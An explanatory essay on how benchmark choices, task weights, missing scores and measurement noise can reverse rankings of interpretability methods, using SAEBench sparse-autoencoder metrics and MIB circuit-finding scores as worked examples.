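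Researchers also have to agree on which direction is better for each metric before they list or combine the scores. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tests whether an SAE made for a full language model still works after half of the model's weights have been removed. It reports absorption, reconstruction, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, but not sparse probing, automated interpretability or unlearning. Its caption treats higher absorption as better, although the raw score measures a failure and SAEBench subtracts it from 1 before plotting it. At one point in the model, the original SAE has a mean absorption of 0.106, and an SAE trained specifically for the reduced model has 0.355. The original SAE is therefore better on this metric under SAEBench's convention, contrary to the caption, and this result fits the paper's conclusion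 that retraining may be unnecessary.

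## How can the choice of tasks reverse a ranking?

The choice of tasks can decide which method ranks first, even when the metric stays the same. MIB's circuit track, for example, reports one metric for the same methods on several tasks and language models, and three of those methods each have the best mean on some selection of tasks.

### The circuit track

The track compares circuit-finding methods, not architectures, so a good score means that the method found a faithful circuit, not that the model is easy to interpret.

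There are four tasks. One is to finish a sentence with the right name, as in the example with Mary and John. The others are adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions, which come in an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues use a model for a task only if it gets at least 75% of the answers right, so the results table has eleven columns, each for one task and one model. (A twelfth column, for a small model with a known circuit, uses a different metric and can't join the averages.)

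A circuit's faithfulness f is 1 if it prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. To disable the rest of the model, the benchmark replaces its activations with those from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with different names. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges. Lower is better. If faithfulness is 0.6 for all circuits with up to half of the edges and 1 for all larger ones, CMD is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Circuits made of random edges score about 0.7.

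Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes. Measuring each effect separately would take one run of the model per edge. EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradients at several points between the counterfactual input and the original one. EAP-IG-activations does the same between the activations those two inputs produce.

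### Three methods on eleven columns

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reprint the CMD scores of all three methods.

| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names | Qwen-2.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 | **0.01** |
| Names | Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | **0.03** |
| Names | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
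| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | **0.00** | **0.00** |
| Colours | Qwen-2.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | **0.05** |
| Colours | Gemma-2 | 0.08 | **0.06** | 0.07 |
| Colours | Llama-3.1 | **0.09** | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science, easy | Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Science, easy | Llama-3.1 | **0.11** | **0.11** | 0.30 |
| Science, hard | Llama-3.1 | **0.18** | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| *Arithmetic mean* | | 0.075 | **0.068** | 0.095 |

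EAP-IG-inputs has the lowest mean, consistent with Mueller and colleagues' statement that it performs best on average. EAP-IG-activations has the highest mean but wins by pairwise majority. It beats EAP-IG-inputs on four columns, loses on three and ties on four, and it beats EAP on five, loses on three and ties on three. It also has the best average rank, at 1.86, against 2.00 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.14 for EAP. More decimal places would probably break the ties, but EAP-IG-inputs would have to win at least three of its four ties with EAP-IG-activations to reverse the result between them.

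The published scores are rounded too coarsely to determine the order by geometric mean. Two methods have a rounded score of 0.00 on arithmetic, which would give both a perfect geometric mean of zero. Without the arithmetic column, EAP-IG-inputs gets 0.052 and EAP-IG-activations gets 0.053, but the order would change if one of the two 0.01 scores for EAP-IG-activations were 0.008 before rounding.

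The mean and the majority disagree because the methods' scores are much further apart on some columns than on others. EAP-IG-activations beats EAP-IG-inputs on four columns by a total of 0.06 and loses on three by a total of 0.35. Two of the eleven columns, the science questions on Llama, account for 0.34 of that loss and so decide the comparison of means. Removing just one column, names on Qwen, where EAP trails EAP-IG-inputs by 0.13, would give EAP the lower mean of the two.

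### Fifteen ways to choose the tasks

A benchmark's designers could have chosen any of 15 combinations of these four tasks. The next table shows which method would have had the lowest mean for each combination, with every available column weighted equally.

| Tasks included | Number of combinations | Lowest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Names and science, with or without the others | 4 | EAP-IG-inputs |
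| Names but not science | 4 | EAP-IG-activations |
| No names | 7 | EAP in five, ties in two |

EAP-IG-inputs ranks first when the tasks include both names and science. EAP has its worst result relative to the other methods on names, and EAP-IG-activations has its worst on science. Without the three science columns, EAP-IG-activations has the best (lowest) mean, 0.041, followed by EAP-IG-inputs with 0.048 and EAP with 0.063. Some of the results without names are very close. On colours alone, for example, EAP scores 0.080 and EAP-IG-activations 0.083, a gap too small to trust after rounding.

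Arora and colleagues' choice of columns has already reversed part of this ranking. They tested their attribution method, RelP, only on Llama. Over the five Llama columns, they report average scores of 0.08 for EAP, 0.10 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.16 for EAP-IG-activations (lower is better), so a reader of their table would conclude that EAP is better than EAP-IG-inputs. RelP also averages 0.08, but they describe it as best on three tasks and second best on two, which makes it look stronger than its average does.

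Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) made a similar count for language benchmarks in *The Benchmark Lottery*, which argues that a method's reputation depends partly on whether it happens to suit the tasks its field has adopted. They averaged the scores of more than 55 models over every possible subset of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. The 70 subsets with four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different lists of the top three. Many of the models were variants of the same Transformer design, so small gaps between them may explain some of these changes.

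Another of their cases is Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks in their table. Among the combinations of tasks they list, the four that leave out just one task had three different winners. On VTAB, a collection of 19 image tasks, the Kendall correlation between the overall ranking of 32 models and the ranking on a single task averaged only about 0.60, and it was negative for some tasks.

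Dehghani and colleagues also describe how a few tasks can dominate a mean. In a suite of 46 Atari games, programs outscore people by orders of magnitude on a few games, such as Atlantis. Those games largely determine the mean, so researchers increasingly report the median.

The choice of tasks can favour an architecture as well as a method. Seven of the nine tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that these tasks favour Transformers that can process the texts together, even though this is often impractical at scale. Other equally practical tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop different architectures.

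### How much weight reverses an order?

Dropping a task sets its weight to zero, but a smaller change in weights may be enough to reverse an order. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the CMD scores of methods A and B on column i, and let the weights wᵢ be positive and add up to 1. A's weighted mean is lower than B's exactly when

w₁(b₁ − a₁) + w₂(b₂ − a₂) + … + wₙ(bₙ − aₙ) > 0.

Suppose A leads by an average of p on one group of columns, and B leads by an average of q on the rest. If the group has a total weight of w, the weighted sum is wp − (1 − w)q. A therefore has the better mean when

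w > q / (p + q).

EAP-IG-inputs leads EAP-IG-activations by an average of 0.113 on the three science columns and trails it by an average of 0.006 on the other eight. With equal weights inside each group, EAP-IG-inputs scores higher overall if science has more than about 5% of the total weight. Science has 27% in the plain mean, so only someone who considered science almost irrelevant would prefer EAP-IG-activations based on these scores.

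The lead of EAP-IG-inputs over EAP is less secure. EAP-IG-inputs leads by an average of 0.038 on the four name columns, while EAP leads by an average of 0.010 on the other seven. EAP-IG-inputs therefore ranks higher only if the name columns get more than 21% of the weight. They get 36% in the plain mean, but a researcher could easily defend giving them a fifth, which would put EAP ahead.

If method A does at least as well as method B on every task and better on at least one, A ranks higher under any positive weights, because every weighted difference between their scores is zero or in A's favor, and at least one is in A's favor. If each method beats the other on some task, either can rank first when nearly all the weight is on a task where it does better.

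EAP-IG-inputs dominates EAP on MIB's other circuit metric, the circuit performance ratio (CPR). CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve itself, so higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful components may favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP in all eleven columns, so no selection or weighting of these columns could put EAP ahead.

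*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM, a newer method that changes how gradients pass through parts of the model that interact. GIM beats EAP and EAP's two IG variants on CPR in every column. On CMD it is only about as good as the IG variants, so its lead over them depends on the metric.

When a benchmark compares more than two methods, one of them may never have the best weighted mean, even though no other method dominates it. Suppose A has errors of 0 and 10 on two tasks, B has 10 and 0, and C has 6 and 6. Neither A nor B dominates C, but under any weights at least one of them has a mean of 5 or less, while C's mean is always 6. Someone who cares most about each method's worst task would still choose C, because its largest error is 6 and the others' is 10.

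### Tasks that count more than once

The name task has 36% of the weight because all four models can do it, while only Llama appears in the arithmetic and hard science columns. Nobody chose that weight to reflect the task's importance. The weights are also uneven across models, with Llama at 45% and GPT-2 at 9%.

A researcher could instead average within each task or model before averaging across them.

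| What counts equally | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven columns | 0.075 | **0.068** | 0.095 |
| Four models | 0.070 | **0.056** | 0.067 |
| Four tasks | 0.066 | **0.060** | 0.085 |
| Five tasks, with easy and hard science separate | **0.082** | 0.083 | 0.129 |

The last two rows differ only in whether easy and hard science questions count as one task or two. Splitting them puts EAP ahead by about 0.001, a lead that could be due to rounding. Still, the comparison shows how reasonable people could pick different winners from the same scores.

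Adding near-copies of a task has the same effect as giving it more weight. If A has a net lead of L over B across all columns, but B leads by d on one of them, then k extra copies of that column put B ahead when kd > L. EAP-IG-inputs has a net lead of 0.08 over EAP, but EAP leads by 0.05 on colours with Llama, so two more columns like that one would reverse their order. EAP-IG-activations, however, would need ten extra copies of its best column to overtake EAP-IG-inputs.

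An extra model can also duplicate the scores of an existing one, which gives those scores more weight in the mean. If Mueller and colleagues had added a model on which every method scored as it did on Llama, EAP and EAP-IG-inputs would have had exactly the same mean. A second such model would have put EAP ahead.

Copies are easy to overlook when the tasks have different names. Dehghani and colleagues point out that two VTAB tasks use the same pictures of simple shapes, one for counting objects and one for judging distance, so that type of picture gets double weight in the overall score. Performance on the distance task is also negatively correlated with that score.

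Adding another column like hard science would also turn the 4–3 majority for EAP-IG-activations into a tie. It would not affect dominance, because copying a column can't give a win to a method that has none.

### Methods with missing scores

In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition. Under the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), teams didn't have to submit results for every model and task. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The organisers marked the best and second-best method in each column, separately for CMD and CPR, rather than ranking the methods by an overall score. They concluded that there was no clear winner.

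One entry, Hybrid-Ens, averages the edge scores from EAP, its two IG variants and a slower method that learns which edges to remove. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that it performed best overall on the leaderboard, with the lowest CMD and the highest CPR. But the organisers' table has its scores for only three of the eleven columns: names on GPT-2 and Qwen, and colours on Qwen.

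Hybrid-Ens has a mean CMD of 0.030 over the three columns where it has scores, less than a third of the 0.095 that EAP-IG-activations averages over all eleven. On the same three columns, EAP-IG-activations also averages 0.030, so the apparent advantage of Hybrid-Ens comes entirely from the columns it lacks, which include the science questions on Llama.

Arad and colleagues single out one entry for its CMD scores. It keeps edges whose estimated effects have the same sign across different samples of the data, and it covers nine columns. It is best or joint best on four of them, but its score of 0.45 on colours with Llama raises its mean to 0.080, compared with 0.047 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.041 for EAP-IG-activations on the same nine columns. Without colours on Llama, the entry would average 0.034, slightly better than EAP-IG-inputs on the remaining eight columns.

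A third team, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), scored whole paths through the model instead of single edges. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, they report top-ranking results for GPT-2. On the name task, their method has a CMD of 0.02 with GPT-2, tied for best in the table, but 0.57 with Qwen. Readers could not have seen this difference if the team had submitted only the GPT-2 result.

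Missing scores also create a false gap in the competition's other track, which tests methods for locating single variables. One team entered a nonlinear method and a simpler version called orthogonal. The nonlinear method averages 81.6% over all its reported columns, and the orthogonal one averages 74.5% over all of its own. On the five columns they share, the averages are 79.0% and 78.8%. The overall averages differ more because only the orthogonal method has a score on a hard arithmetic task, and only the nonlinear method has scores on two easier columns. Arad and colleagues rightly describe the two methods as performing comparably.

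Scores may be missing because a method needs too much computation to run on a large model. For instance, testing every edge by running the model is practical only on small models. Arad and colleagues warn against assuming that this is why an entry lacks scores, since the team may have had too little memory or too little time before the deadline. In either case, the missing scores are concentrated on the larger models, where the methods' CMD scores differ most.

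*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to rank systems when some scores are missing. Suppose a task ranks A above B, and C has no score. From best to worst, the complete ranking could be CAB, ACB or ABC. The method treats these as equally likely, so C beats A with probability one third and B with probability two thirds. It adds up these probabilities over all tasks and ranks the systems by their totals, as in the Borda count.

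To test their method, Himmi and colleagues removed scores at random from four language benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with the complete ones. When 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, the Kendall correlation with the complete ranking was more than 0.1 higher for their method than for averaging the available scores. The two methods agreed on the best system only 10% of the time on GLUE and 52% of the time on GEM, a benchmark for generated text.

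Testing by removing scores at random favours a method that assumes a missing system could rank anywhere. With n other systems on a task, a system without a score gets an average of n/2 wins, while one that comes last gets none. A team that expects to do badly on a task would therefore gain by leaving it out, and a team with a strong method would lose points if it couldn't afford to run that method on the task.

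Applying this method to Hybrid-Ens and the three EAP methods, with ties split evenly, gives the following totals.

| Method | Columns with scores | Points (out of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-Ens | 3 | **18.0** |
| EAP-IG-activations | 11 | 17.9 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 11 | 16.3 |
| EAP | 11 | 13.9 |

Hybrid-Ens ranks first, although 12 of its 18 points are for columns where it has no score. Its performance on those columns is unknown, but the points count the same in the final ranking as points for real wins.

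Hybrid-Ens has no scores for eight of the eleven columns. Its mean CMD over all eleven would be 0.008 if it were perfect on those eight, and 0.53 if it did no better on them than random circuits. The means of all three EAP methods fall within that range, so the available scores aren't enough to tell whether Hybrid-Ens is better or worse than any of them on the full benchmark. The paper that introduced GIM sensibly leaves Hybrid-Ens's average blank in its CPR table and lists only its available scores.

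## How much of a ranking is noise or invalid measurement?

Every rule for combining scores takes the scores as given, but a score may change when someone runs the same test again, and even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. In May 2026, Chanin checked SAEBench for both problems by repeating its tests on one SAE, testing SAEs at many points during their training, and comparing scores with true quality on artificial data. The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sae-probes, a later addition to SAEBench that does sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. It leaves out absorption and unlearning.

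### Running the same test again

Chanin ran each test five times on an SAE with 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and changed only the random seed, which decides, for instance, which 1,000 latents the interpretability test samples. The SAE stays the same, so any spread in its scores is noise. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two equally good SAEs, each tested once, has a standard deviation of s√2. Chanin calls a difference reliable if it exceeds

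2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s,

where 2.78 is the usual 95% cut-off for a standard deviation estimated from five values.

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
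| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Repeating the tests lowers these thresholds. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3s with three runs per SAE and about 1.5s with five. The audit's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula. The noise differs between SAEs, often by a factor of up to two, so the thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs.

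### A lead on six of eight metrics

In Ghosh and colleagues' results for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, BatchTopK beats JumpReLU on six of the eight SAEBench metrics, ties on one and loses on one. Chanin's audit covers five of those eight metrics. The thresholds for SCR and TPP in the next table come from applying his formula to the noise with 20 latents removed.

| Metric | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Difference | Smallest reliable difference |
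|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.731 | 0.718 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.831 | 0.813 | **0.018** | 0.016 |
| SCR | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| TPP | 0.019 | 0.022 | −0.003 | 0.06 |
| RAVEL | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Only the difference in automated interpretability passes at the 95% level, and it does so narrowly. Even that is weak evidence, because five independent comparisons at this level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive.

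Ranks and normalised scores hide this. If these are the only two entrants, min-max scaling turns every difference into a full point, so BatchTopK averages 0.8 and JumpReLU 0.2. Their average ranks are 1.2 and 1.8. Counting every unreliable difference as a tie changes the average ranks to 1.4 and 1.6. But such ties can be inconsistent, since A can tie with B, and B with C, while A still beats C.

The plain mean of the five scores is 0.485 for BatchTopK and 0.478 for JumpReLU, a gap of about 0.007. If the metrics' errors are independent, each mean has a standard deviation of about 0.0041, and a lead would have to be at least 0.011 to be reliable. TPP accounts for about 61% of the noise variance in the mean, although the two SAEs barely differ on it. Dropping TPP would make the mean more precise, lowering its standard deviation to 0.0032.

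Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK holds up better. It exceeds the threshold on four of the five metrics, and Matryoshka's deficit on the fifth, automated interpretability, is only 0.011, which is too small to count. But two of those four metrics are SCR and TPP. The thresholds also cover only the noise in testing a finished SAE, not the variation between SAEs trained from the same design.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

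To measure that second kind of noise, Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested group sizes each training step used. Chanin trained each variant with three different seeds and tested the SAEs repeatedly during training. The audit split the variance of each metric into parts due to the variant, the training seed, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

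For sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variance and the training seed for 71%. The variant accounted for more than 20% in only seven of 34 metrics, and pure noise would produce a share that high less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven were basic measures that Chanin groups under reconstruction, including the share of latents that ever activate. The other three were RAVEL's main score and sae-probes with one and with five latents. Some of the 34 metrics are the same test at different settings, such as SCR with seven different numbers of removed latents, so they aren't all independent.

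On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each training seed. If the winners were random, this would happen on about 13 metrics (38%).

A second panel had four SAEs that differed much more: BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each with 50 and with 100 active latents. Here the metrics mostly agreed about which SAEs were better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.44 between pairs of metrics. Among the similar Matryoshka variants, it was 0.08. Four SAEs make for coarse correlations, but the gap matters a great deal for a combined score. Suppose each metric is the sum of something all metrics share and an independent remainder. If the average correlation between n metrics is r, the shared part makes up

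nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of the variance of their mean. With eight metrics, that is 86% for a correlation of 0.44 and 41% for 0.08. A mean of eight metrics can therefore give a fairly stable order of very different SAEs, while its order of similar ones depends mostly on the metrics' separate quirks and on the weights. Most papers that propose a refinement to an SAE make the second kind of comparison.

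### Comparing scores with known features

Metrics that are repeatable and agree with each other may still be wrong. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, which are sums of 16,384 known directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. True quality is the average cosine similarity between an SAE's learned directions and the true directions, after matching them one to one. The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the 35 SAEs correlates with their ranking by true quality, for features the SAEs have room to learn.

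| Metric | Few latents | Middle setting | Many latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | **−0.64** |

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tend to get worse SCR scores. With 10 removed, SCR scores correlate well with quality, but a perfect SAE that Chanin included, which reads and writes the true features exactly, still ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP correlates with quality at larger settings, but this is suspect because the correlation is even stronger when the test uses features that the SAEs are too small to represent.

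SAEBench's published comparison removes 20 latents, and SCR's correlation with true quality was still positive at that setting, so the result for 500 latents doesn't show that the published SCR ranking is reversed. But when Chanin changed how often and how strongly the artificial features occur, the correlation with 10 latents removed ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, with only five trained SAEs in each case. It is therefore uncertain whether the correlation is positive on a real language model.

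Chanin's other argument against SCR is that it falls as some SAEs train for longer. With 20 latents removed, SCR declined for both BatchTopK SAEs but rose slightly for the Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents. Chanin takes a decline as proof that the metric is bad, which assumes that training makes SAEs better. Training does improve reconstruction, but it also rewards absorption, which could make concepts harder to separate. The artificial data are stronger evidence because they don't depend on that assumption.

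Adding a metric that is negatively correlated with true quality harms an average more than adding one that is uncorrelated with it. Suppose two standardised metrics each have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality and their errors are independent. Their mean has a correlation of 0.81 with true quality. Adding a third metric that is pure noise lowers this to 0.70, and adding one with a correlation of −0.64 lowers it to 0.51. Subtracting that last metric would raise the correlation to 0.85, but researchers can only know which sign to use if they know the true features.

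### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Let each of n metrics have an error with standard deviation σ, and let any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their mean then has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If eight metrics each have an error with standard deviation σ = 0.1, the standard error of their average is 0.035 when the errors are independent and 0.075 when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more metrics cannot reduce the standard error below 0.071.

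Errors can also cancel when scores are averaged. RAVEL's score is the mean of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. Across Chanin's five runs, the parts had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their mean was only 0.001. Independent errors would have given 0.013. A likely reason is that a stronger edit changes more of both kinds of fact, which raises the first part about as much as it lowers the second.

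Chanin also built an SAE with a shared error in mind, shuffling the decoder so that each latent writes another latent's direction into the model. This makes the SAE useless for editing.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Automated interpretability | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |

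Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability depend only on when latents activate, so neither they nor their average would detect the damage. SCR and TPP do detect it, but Chanin advises against using them. Anyone who follows that advice should keep RAVEL or a reconstruction metric in the set.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar weakness using partly random SAEs. In one version, every latent's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability (against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs), 0.69 on sparse probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on RAVEL (against 0.72). The unweighted mean of the three scores would be 0.76 for the restricted SAEs and 0.78 for the ordinary ones.

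The "partly random" SAEs could still learn, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any new direction, and the encoder was unconstrained. When *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixed the decoder directions completely, RAVEL scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so that metric is sensitive to fully random directions. Sparse probing scores hardly changed, and at an L0 of 225 both the fixed and the ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.70. The paper attributes this to some of the tens of thousands of latents matching almost any concept by chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, and in many settings found similar interpretability scores for trained and randomised models.

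The way a test is built can introduce a shared error too. In "fuzzing", a language model reads a latent's description and a text with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that the code behind one public collection of these tests marks more words in the wrong examples than in the right ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. A rule that ignores the description and only checks whether a text has the number of marks used in wrong examples gets a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models in the collection. Repeating the test under many settings would not expose this flaw, because a cue that is always present adds no variance.

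The cue doesn't seem to have affected the published scores much. When Chen gave right and wrong examples the same pattern of marks, one judge's score changed by only 0.001, and Chen found no proof that any published ranking is wrong. SAEBench's own interpretability test shows texts without marks, so it can't have this flaw.

### How the pipeline affects interpretability scores

Chanin's audit found automated interpretability to be fairly repeatable, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that such scores depend more on the testing pipeline than on the SAE. The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Chanin changed the seed but kept SAEBench's pipeline, whereas *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* changed the collection of texts, the examples drawn from it, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of those descriptions. It tested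 these changes on four metrics, using SAEs from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

Together, these choices caused more variance than the SAE's design on every metric and both models. In simulation, a language model uses the description to predict how strongly a latent responds to each word. On Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the choice of texts accounted for 50%. (Detection, the closest of the four to SAEBench's test, asks which whole texts activate the latent.)

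The study also measured the share of variance in latents' scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, where 1 means all of it. For detection on Pythia, the share was 0.82 when the same description was reworded, but 0.18 when new examples were drawn. For simulation, it was about zero with new examples. The ten best latents under one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be among the ten best under another.

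Much of this noise averages out across an SAE's latents. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of texts, even though the scores of individual latents changed a lot. Mean simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. A collection of texts that raises every SAE's score equally also adds variance without changing any ranking. The study therefore gives more reason to distrust comparisons of scores from different papers than comparisons of SAEs within one benchmark. The shares also depend on which designs and texts the researchers chose, and three SAE designs from each model are a small sample.

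Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that benchmarks weight all latents equally when averaging, although a few latents supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median SAE they tested, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, an equal-weight mean gives those ten only 0.06% of the weight. They also found that the latents with the largest share of activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so an equal-weight mean can make an SAE look easier to interpret than it is in use.

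### Do interpretability scores predict usefulness?

One way to check a score's validity is to see whether it predicts something people want. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. They scored each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's test and its steering with AxBench's harmonic mean. The Kendall correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

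The correlation between the two scores was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and slightly negative at an L0 of 520. Averaged over groups of SAEs with the same sparsity, it was 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Sparse SAEs may do better on both scores, which would explain part of the overall correlation of 0.298. But both scores are noisy, and noise weakens a correlation, so the underlying qualities may be more closely related than that figure suggests.

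Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next word. This improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering and interpretability scores fell to about zero. For anyone who picks latents this way, an average of the two scores would therefore combine nearly unrelated measurements, and an interpretability score alone would be a poor guide to which SAE to steer with.

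### Do more tasks help?

The most reliable metric in Chanin's audit, sae-probes, also uses the most datasets. On the main SAE, sae-probes with one latent had about a ninth of the noise of ordinary sparse probing. Using 113 datasets instead of five would cut independent noise by a factor of less than five, so sae-probes' more careful way of fitting classifiers may also have helped. The gain was smaller on other SAEs, and on one for Llama-3.1-8B the two metrics were equally noisy. Still, sae-probes separated the panel of very different SAEs better than any other metric except reconstruction. Chanin concludes that other tests should also use more, and more varied, datasets.

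Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why this has a limit. They studied leaderboards for AI agents, in which a language model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. They define reliability as the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With t tasks and k scaffolds, it is

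V / (V + V_task/t + V_scaffold/k + V_rest/(tk)).

V is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_task and V_scaffold measure how much models' relative performance depends on the task and on the scaffold, and V_rest is the remaining variance. The formula omits difficulty that a task poses equally for every model, because it can't change their order. As t grows, the terms divided by t shrink toward zero but V_scaffold/k stays, so reliability can't exceed V / (V + V_scaffold/k).

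Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding even infinitely many similar tasks to any of the nine benchmarks they studied would raise the reliability of its model rankings by at most about 0.10. On one test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The formula also applies to SAEs if the type of test replaces the scaffold. If V is 1, V_task 10, V_scaffold 1 and V_rest 0, a single type of test has a reliability of 0.25 with five datasets and 0.48 with 113, and no number of datasets raises it above 0.50. Splitting the 113 datasets between two types of test gives 0.63. The SAE with the shuffled decoder is a real example of this limit. It scored 0.881 on sae-probes, the same as the original, and more datasets of the same kind would not have separated them.

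Pooling different tests helps only if they measure something in common. Hardy and colleagues found evidence that tests of agents do. Their pooled estimates agreed better with four outside benchmarks than simple averages did, with a mean Kendall correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. For similar SAEs, the mean rank correlation between metrics is 0.08, so there is little common signal to pool.

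## What can replace a single average?

An average ranks every pair of entrants, even when their metrics have little in common. A researcher can instead rank only the pairs on which the scores agree, show how the ranking depends on the weights, estimate one hidden quality behind all the scores, or derive the weights from a stated purpose.

### Partial orders

A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. The simplest version ranks A above B if, and only if, A dominates B. The entrants that no other entrant dominates form the Pareto front.

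*Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) applies this rule separately to eight training problems, producing a partial order for each. It compares three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. The two criteria are the lowest test loss within a fixed time and the time needed to reach a given loss.

They measured how typical each of these orders is instead of averaging them. A partial order lies between a group of others if it includes every comparison they all share and each comparison it includes appears in at least one of them. If one problem shows only that A beats B, and another shows only that A beats C, the order in which A beats both lies between them. An order's depth is, roughly, the share of suitable groups of observed orders that it lies between. The most typical order, with a depth of 0.65, was a complete ranking with plain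 gradient descent in the middle. The least typical, with a depth of 0.29, came from training an older type of network on *War and Peace*, where plain gradient descent beat two methods designed to improve on it. A benchmark's designers could use this result to decide whether that problem belongs in the suite.

*Union-Free Generic Depth for Non-Standard Data* (2024) extends the depth measure to other kinds of data. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (2024) applies the measure to methods for choosing a language model's next word, using one partial order for each of 1,314 prompts.

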